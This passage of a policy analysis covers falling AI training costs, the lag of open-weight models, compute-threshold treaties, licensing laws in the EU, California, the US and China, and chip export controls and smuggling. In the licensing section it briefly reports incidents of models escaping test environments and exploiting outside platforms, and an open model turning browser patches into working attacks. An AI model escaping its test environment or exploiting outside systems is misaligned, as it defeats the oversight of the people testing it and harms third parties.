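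Epoch AI's article gives a guess that the cost of training a model to a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The evidence is too poor to settle on a number, but a ten-thousandfold reduction would take decades only if nearly all of these estimates were too high. On the figures in the table, the cost of training keeps a given ability out of reach of a buyer of eight chips for between two and six years.

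### Running a strong open model

A finished model has to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At two bytes each, they take up 5.6 terabytes. Users can often compress weights to half a byte each with little loss of quality, which would reduce the total to 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five of them could hold the compressed model, and a standard eight-chip server would leave room for the text the model was processing.

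AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a server with several of them costs several hundred thousand. Most individuals can't afford one, but a university or a well-funded criminal group could, and other people can rent one by the hour.

Producing an answer takes far less computing than training the model. A large model that uses 50 billion of its weights at a time needs about 100 billion operations to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 10^14 operations, a trillionth of the computing in a training run of 10^26 operations.

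Smaller models take longer to catch up with the best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A home user with one card might therefore wait about a year for an ability that someone with a server could have within months.

### How far open models lag behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared open and closed models by their scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

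Using its own index, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking and related skills, which matter more for misuse than average ability does. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. Closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, and open models are even further behind those.

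These lags are much shorter than the years in the table because the companies that publish weights can afford large training runs themselves. At a sixfold yearly rate, four months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.8, so an open developer relying on that alone would still need more than half the leader's compute. But the cost of training keeps an ability scarce only until somebody who can pay for it publishes the weights, because then nobody else has to train the model.

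### Barnett's case for acting before training

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues for early control because training an AI model takes far more chips than running it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how governments could halt dangerous AI development. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Until someone trains a dangerous model, governments need to watch only the large data centres, but afterwards they would have to watch every small cluster that could run a copy.

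A government could order a company to delete every copy of a model and still be unable to prove to a rival government that none survived. Developers save many copies during training and spread them over many chips, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte.

Barnett therefore describes an international agreement that would ban training runs using more than a set amount of compute, called the *compute threshold*. Governments would move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new ones from the factory. People could keep using existing models. The agreement would also have to restrict research, because algorithmic progress would otherwise let developers train dangerous models below the threshold. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by a factor of six each year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 4.6 × 10^23 within three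 years to stop the same model.

The restrictions on research look like the weakest part of the plan. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, which might work for a time because few people can advance the leading models. But Barnett accepts that researchers could move, as Slater did, to a country that refused to cooperate, and that AI systems able to do the research themselves would make rules for human researchers much less effective.

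It is also unclear how much time is left. When Anthropic's training figures came out, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, called them "really bad news" for agreements based on monitoring compute, since smaller and less visible clusters might be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depended on how much compute the more dangerous abilities needed, and guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had taken more than 10^26 operations. Barnett concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and recommends starting with cheaper steps such as tracking chips and keeping chip production concentrated. Those steps would be worth taking even if the full agreement never happened, though they would do little about models already public.

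### Can the leaders use their head start?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that efficiency gains also help whoever already has the most compute. When training becomes six times cheaper, a small developer can afford to train last year's best model, but a large one can use the savings to train a better model. Large developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous ability first, and they can run many more copies of their models. They could use the time before others catch up to find security flaws, design vaccines or improve the detection of attacks.

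This reply is strongest where attackers have to beat a defender who is also using AI. A bank whose model finds flaws that a thief's model misses is better off, even if the thief's model improves every month. The reply is much weaker where an ability is dangerous above some fixed level. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, that help is just as useful when a laboratory elsewhere has a better model, unless the laboratory has already produced a defence and people have received it.

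Getting a defence to people can take longer than inventing it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, but it didn't have to find the flaws itself, because the fixes showed where they were.

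## Licensing the developers of large AI models

A training run of 10^26 operations still costs more than $100 million, so few companies attempt one, and a government could require each of them to get permission first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar proposal to a US Senate committee in May 2023. He wanted a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of ability and to withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards.

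A licensing law has to settle who needs a licence, what they must show, who can refuse them and what happens if they go ahead anyway. Suppose an agency required a licence for every training run above 10^26 operations. Before training, a developer might have to show that the model's weights would be hard to steal and that its staff could shut the model down. Before release, it would submit the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen. The agency could refuse the release or limit it to certain customers. A developer that went ahead without approval would face a fine, a court order or the loss of its licence.

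A licence required only at release does not address the risk that a model escapes during testing. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

### Licences, registers and reports

A true licence makes it illegal for a developer to go ahead until an official agrees. Registration only requires developers to identify themselves and their models. The American radio licences of 1912, which officials could not refuse, were closer to registration. A reporting law requires developers to disclose what they have done or what has gone wrong, and developers can decline a voluntary review.

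These weaker rules can help governments prepare to license developers. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly argued that governments first needed to know who was building large models. A regulator can hardly judge applications if it doesn't know what the applicants' existing models can do.

### The law in December 2026

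No American or European law requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a large general-purpose model. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that point or learning that it will. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add smaller models because of their abilities or number of users.

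These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore stop a model, but only after the developer has decided to release it.

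California relies mainly on disclosure. The state's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers have 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat. According to the same analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped compulsory independent audits to satisfy opponents.

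*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules, and argues that California should get better at checking what companies tell it. The public can't do much of the checking, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests. The penalties are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation, which by Josh You's estimate is what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in about 13 minutes.

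New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the New York and California laws cover only developers, while an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have put duties on auditors and companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

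Newsom has since moved towards stricter control. On 18 November 2026 his office released recommendations that the state set safety standards itself and require independent testing during training, development and use. Under the proposals, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Compulsory testing would amount to licensing if developers could not release models that failed. None of these proposals is law yet, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. Newsom has already signed laws setting up a framework for independent safety verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

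The federal government reviews some models before release, officially only if the developer agrees. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that an order President Trump signed on 2 June set up classified NSA tests of what models can do in cyberattacks. Officials decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

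The White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models made by American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). That spares many small developers a review, but it also means that releases nobody can reverse go unreviewed. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) questioned in July whether the review was really voluntary, and a company that sells to the government may feel that it can't refuse.

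China has the nearest thing to a licence. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. Officials examine the filing and can delay it, and the provider cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the filing is complete. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services. A company that builds on a filed model goes through a simpler registration.

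A 2024 technical standard shows that Chinese officials want a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, many of them political, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones. The second requirement discourages providers from blocking every sensitive subject to be safe. The rules don't cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable it is.

| | What brings a model under the rules | Approval before release? | Main sanction |
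|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | No | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
| California | More than 10^26 operations; some duties also depend on revenue | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US federal review | Ability in cyberattacks | No | None, if the review is truly voluntary |
| China | A public service that could influence opinion | In practice, yes | Suspension of the service |

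### What a threshold of 10^26 misses

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold no publicly known model had reached. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California law uses the same threshold.

The threshold now misses much of what it was meant to cover. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year stayed below it, many by a wide margin. As backslashN noted on LessWrong, the company's figures include the later stages of training. SB 53 counts those stages too, so most of that year's models from a leading developer fall outside its definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one model above the threshold,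 but a rival whose models all stayed below it would not be.

Algorithmic progress explains much of the problem. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10^25 by December 2026, just above the European threshold. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would offset about 15 months of progress at that rate, after which legislators would have to lower it again. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. This yearly review is a sensible precaution, but the legislature still has to act on the recommendations.

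Distillation creates another gap. A developer could train a large model for internal use, then distil it into a smaller one and sell only that. Unless the law also counts the compute used to train the larger model, the smaller one may fall below the threshold despite having many of the same abilities.

Compute is useful for licensing because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when a regulator can still refuse a license. Developers would also find it hard to understate compute by much if the regulator could see the chip records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) rated it the best of the cost-based measures but recommended combining it with others.

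### Spending, ability and loss

Thresholds based on money are easy to check against a company's accounts, and they keep small firms out of the rules. Revenue alone is a poor test because it would miss companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist and had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling anything. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, instead lists several measures of size, including raising more than $1 billion, spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and employing more than 500 people in AI work. It covers only developers that also have a system above a set level of ability. California's Legislative Analyst's Office describes a proposal with similar tests, under which a seven-member commission would regulate the companies and set the ability threshold.

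None of these measures of size shows whether a model is dangerous. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the best ones, might someday pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Newsom had made much the same objection to SB 1047.

Testing what a model can do addresses the danger more directly, and it would catch a cheap model that is good at hacking. But a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained, so ability tests work better for deciding whether to allow release than for deciding whether to allow training. They also depend on the testers bringing out the model's full abilities, since its owner has reason to want a low score. Keeping the tests classified, as the NSA does, makes it harder to train a model to beat them, but it also makes it harder for developers to plan for them and for anyone outside the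 government to tell whether officials are applying them fairly.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Pretraining loss*, which a developer can measure while training is under way, shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss usually means a more capable model. Kaplan supports sharing such data but notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

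A workable law would probably use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must register and be tested, and the test results to decide which of them need a licence. Developers would then have less to gain from staying just below an arbitrary compute threshold.

### How many developers would a regulator have to watch?

The number of developers who would need a license depends mostly on the threshold. About ten American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, have announced models trained with more than 10^25 operations or could easily afford to train them. China has perhaps another ten, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and there are a few elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. Including military laboratories and companies that don't announce their models, 20 to 50 developers seems a reasonable guess. The costs below use the same assumptions as the $139 million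 estimate for 10^26 operations, and the numbers of developers are rough guesses.

| Threshold in operations | Cost of one run | Developers worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | $139 million | 5 to 15 |
| 10^25 | $14 million | 20 to 50 |
| 10^24 | $1.4 million | Hundreds |
| 10^23 | $139,000 | Thousands |

At either of the top two thresholds, the regulator's job looks manageable. The 1662 Licensing Act tried to limit England to about twenty master printers, who were much harder to track than companies with enormous data centres. If 50 developers each needed 20 full-time inspectors at $300,000 a year per inspector, inspection would cost $300 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in three days.

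If the threshold had to be lowered at the sixfold yearly rate as a dangerous ability became easier to develop, the regulator would have to watch hundreds of developers within three years instead of a dozen. No single government could reach them all. California can regulate the many leading companies based there, and the European Union can threaten to shut a foreign company out of its market, but neither can stop a Chinese developer from training a model in China.

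### The case for licensing and the case against

Supporters of licensing argue that punishment comes too late for the worst harms. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of the most advanced models. A fine works only if the company can pay for the damage, and some damage would exceed what any company could pay. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.3 trillion when it went public in November 2026, but the International Monetary Fund expected COVID-19 to cost the world economy about $12.5 trillion by 2024. A company liable for a loss that large would go bankrupt and leave everyone else to pay most of the cost. This is a strong argument for approval in advance, at least for models that might help someone start an epidemic.

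John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, prefers compulsory transparency to licensing. His *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They expected falling training costs to make a licence impossible to enforce, and warned that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies whose models shared the same weaknesses. Training costs have fallen as they expected, but a licence could still delay the first dangerous models, which the best-funded developers will probably train.

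The federal review also gives some support to their warning about concentration. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the government to publish the framework. Companies that know what the reviewers want can prepare during training, while others may not find out until they are ready to release a model.

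Even public rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If a licence cost $10 million a year in staff, tests and lawyers, Anthropic would hardly notice, while a start-up with a budget of $50 million would spend a fifth of it. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small training runs or paying for the tests themselves. They should also be suspicious of large companies that ask for regulation. A statement signed in November by people as different as the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares accused Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

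Delay hurts the leading companies more. A 30-day review would use up about a third of the 93-day lead that closed models had over open-weight ones in early December. If every developer had to wait, none would fall behind the others, but a company outside the regulator's reach could keep releasing models without waiting.

Officials may also use licensing to reward friends or punish critics. Hashim and colleagues call the current US executive branch "capricious" and note that Anthropic came into its "firing line" earlier in the year. An agency that could refuse the company a licence would have had a powerful way to punish it. Published standards, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to a court would make abuse harder. Judges faulted the encryption export rules for lacking a firm deadline and a proper appeal. These protections could also delay an agency with good reason to stop a model,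 so it would need the power to suspend a model immediately and justify the decision in court within days.

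## Controls on AI chips

California cannot stop a Chinese company from training a large model in China, but the United States can try to keep the company from getting the chips. It has done this since October 2022 by requiring export licences, as it did for encryption in the 1990s. Chips are harder to move across borders than encryption code, which could be printed in a book and scanned back into a computer. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors weighs about 130 kilograms.

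Of everything an AI developer needs, chips are the most like the ephedrine that methamphetamine makers needed. They are physical, officials can count them, and nothing else works nearly as well. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe how few companies make them and their key components. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

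Ephedrine is used up in making methamphetamine, so producers soon ran short when the DEA closed two suppliers in 1995. But an AI developer that can't get new chips can keep using its old ones for years, so a chip embargo mainly prevents growth. That still matters, because developers usually need more computing capacity than they had the year before.

Chips also have no equivalent of the closed system for medical drugs. TSMC is easy to monitor, but most of the problems arise after the first sale, when a server may pass through several companies in several countries.

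### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on AI chips. It relaxed the encryption rules in 2000, when it was called the Bureau of Export Administration. In October 2022, BIS issued a rule requiring a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its best chips to stay under the second limit and sold them to China as the A800 and H800.

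BIS closed that gap a year later by dropping the connection test and relying mainly on *total processing performance*, or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,400 but very fast memory, making it poor for training models but good for running them.

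In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20 as well. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing capacity to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with the H100's speed and more memory, if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. A rule the next month let officials approve such sales case by case. Officials can still approve them, but Nvidia has stopped selling the chip in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia still cannot sell China its newer Blackwell chips.

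Policy towards other countries changed just as often. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, and for the next eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts they still had to follow. BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced new controls.

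### Renting chips in another country

Until that month, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips it was forbidden to import, provided they stayed abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces this to advice that BIS gave in January 2009 and repeated in 2014. BIS advised that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export, because the customer received results, not the hardware. A Shanghai company could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if shipping them to Shanghai required a licence.

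The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented it as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on shipping chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule still regulates the hardware. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is based in one of these countries.

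Twelve million TPP is the combined performance of about 760 H100s. At the training speed assumed earlier, these chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and ten years to perform 10^26. The limit therefore prevents a leading training run at any one site, though 760 chips can serve many users.

The rule counts data centres that share workloads as one, but a Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but would work well for inference, where each chip or small group can answer different users. The rule also depends on what the seller and the data centre know about their customers, so a customer that hides its parent company may evade it.

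Data centres already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever will use them, because BIS sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Sales to buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

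### Counting smuggled chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasted this with reports of vendors openly selling H100 chips in Shenzhen. On 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged to a Senate committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

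The best public estimate of the amount is Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip, so a faster chip counts as more than one. Epoch AI gave a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so the researchers estimated the trade at both ends. They first counted the chips that prosecutors or journalists said had been diverted or gone missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of this total.

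In the larger case, prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through an intermediary. The indictment states that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had recorded only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the other 50,000 went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did.

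The researchers then had to guess what share of diversion had been detected. They assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with 25 per cent as the middle value, partly because investigators detect about that share of tax evasion. The same known cases imply a total eight times as large at 10 per cent as at 80. After discounting for allegations that might be false, Epoch AI got a median of 530,000.

It based a second estimate on sales in China, multiplying the number of dealers there (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000) and adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own supply. This gave a median of 700,000 and an even wider range. The combined figure is a weighted average of the two sets of simulations.

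The rough agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but they are not fully independent because they draw on many of the same news reports. Two earlier estimates are also close. The Center for a New American Security put the number at 140,000 chips in 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk started from the Center's figure, and Epoch AI used the Center's method for counting dealers. If the Center misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

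Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing capacity tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds. Smugglers had switched to Blackwell chips, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100, so counting chips alone would have missed much of the growth.

### The premium on a smuggled chip

Smugglers usually buy the chips through companies in third countries, which send them on and may then disappear. In China, selling the chips isn't a crime. Epoch AI reports that they can sell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

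Under the price formula for smuggled goods, smugglers who faced no penalties or extra costs would have to lose one chip in three to justify charging 1.5 times the ordinary price, and one in two to justify charging double. Seizures on that scale seem very unlikely, so most of the premium probably pays middlemen, compensates people outside China for the risk of prison, and provides a good profit while chips are scarce.

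A company with a fixed budget can buy only half to two-thirds as many chips at these prices. That is a serious handicap for a start-up, but an army that needs a few thousand chips will pay the higher price.

American prosecutors have brought some large cases, and one tally of the federal cases totals about $974 million, a figure that cannot include all the servers in the Supermicro indictment. Big orders help investigators because they attract attention. A broker's $120 million order triggered an inspection by Nvidia, though Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips as diverted. Catching a regular smuggler can also expose years of earlier shipments, although it doesn't recover the chips.

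### What the controls cost

BIS has a budget of $235 million for 2026, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, and it must cover controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025 it still had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for 2027. The increase looks like good value, given that a handful of investigations produced most of what is known about the trade.

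The costs to companies are much larger. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter of 2025 because of the H20 restriction, about 19 times the bureau's budget for this year. According to Faisal, it still earned $2.4 billion last quarter from less advanced chips in China but has told investors to expect nothing from the country. Some of the sales Nvidia loses go to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which can spend the money on catching up.

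Lawful buyers face delays. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export licence applications of all kinds had stalled at BIS, and the November rule will add more. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, said that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He supported extra safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region". His company will gladly install Nvidia's tracking software if that helps its customers get approved.

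### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation doesn't work well for checking a chip's location, because the signals are too weak to reach inside a data centre and easy to fake. The usual proposal is to time a message instead. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret key built into it, so that another computer can't answer in its place, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

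A server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing its reply, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least about 17 milliseconds.

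A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also cause the delay. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it can't show where a missing one has gone. If a chip stops responding, it might be broken, unplugged or in another country, and somebody has to visit the customer to find out.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location check is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres apart. The check also cannot show who is using the chip, so it does not address remote renting. A well-funded opponent might also be able to fake a chip's location, for instance by extracting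 its key.

Even so, location checks would make a large difference to ordinary smuggling, in which someone moves the chips and nobody notices for a year. They would also give customers such as cloud companies a strong reason to account for the chips they have, because those that failed to do so could lose access to future chips.

The checks also look cheap. Transformer cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that the world would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, or at most about 5 per cent of the BIS budget.

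Nvidia already has a version, called Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 processors. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require *neoclouds* (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. It gave no starting date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused. According to Voltgrid News, the signed replies work only on Blackwell and newer chips, although Transformer describes a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s. Many older chips might therefore stay outside the system for some time.

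### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some form of chip tracking. Members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the bill, as drafted, would accept several methods, including on-site inspections, company statements and timed signals. A company's own statement is much weaker evidence than a signed and timed reply, so the bill's effect would depend on which methods the Commerce Department required.

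The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirement. Nvidia did not comment. Its announcement at the end of the month makes the feasibility objection hard to sustain, at least for its newer chips.

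Another objection is that foreign customers may not want American chips that report their location. In 2025, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about hidden controls, and the company replied that its chips had no "kill switches" or back doors. Checking a chip's location by timing its reply requires neither. But a government that distrusts the United States may not care about the difference, and it will have more alternatives if Huawei's chips improve.

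By July 2026 supporters were trying to add the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government objected that the bills threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. The Act is not yet law, but it will probably pass with the defence bill.

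One of the accompanying bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The act would stop officials from loosening the rules for these chips whenever the president changed his mind, as they did with the H20 and H200.

### How visible is a data centre?

Officials who lose track of chips can look for the buildings that house them. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the search gets harder as the building gets smaller. The last column of the table uses the same assumed H100 training speed as before.

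| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Time to perform 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual on a building this small | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 289 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

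Koopmanschap and Barten's dividing line of 10 megawatts rests largely on one test, in which a program recognised every larger data centre in a set of satellite images and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably detect more than this program did, but a deliberately hidden building can also be harder to find than those in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out secret sites with as many as 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw a lot of power day and night.

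Satellites should usually find a site that could perform 10^26 operations within a year, because it would need about 8,000 H100s. They would often miss a site limited to 10^25. If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a dangerous ability from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, which would take about 15 months at a sixfold yearly rate, the relevant sites will start to look like ordinary buildings.

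Satellite pictures could help to enforce a domestic licensing law or a treaty banning large training runs. They are nearly useless against chip smuggling to China, because China has many lawful data centres and one full of smuggled chips looks the same.

### CoCom and the problem of allies

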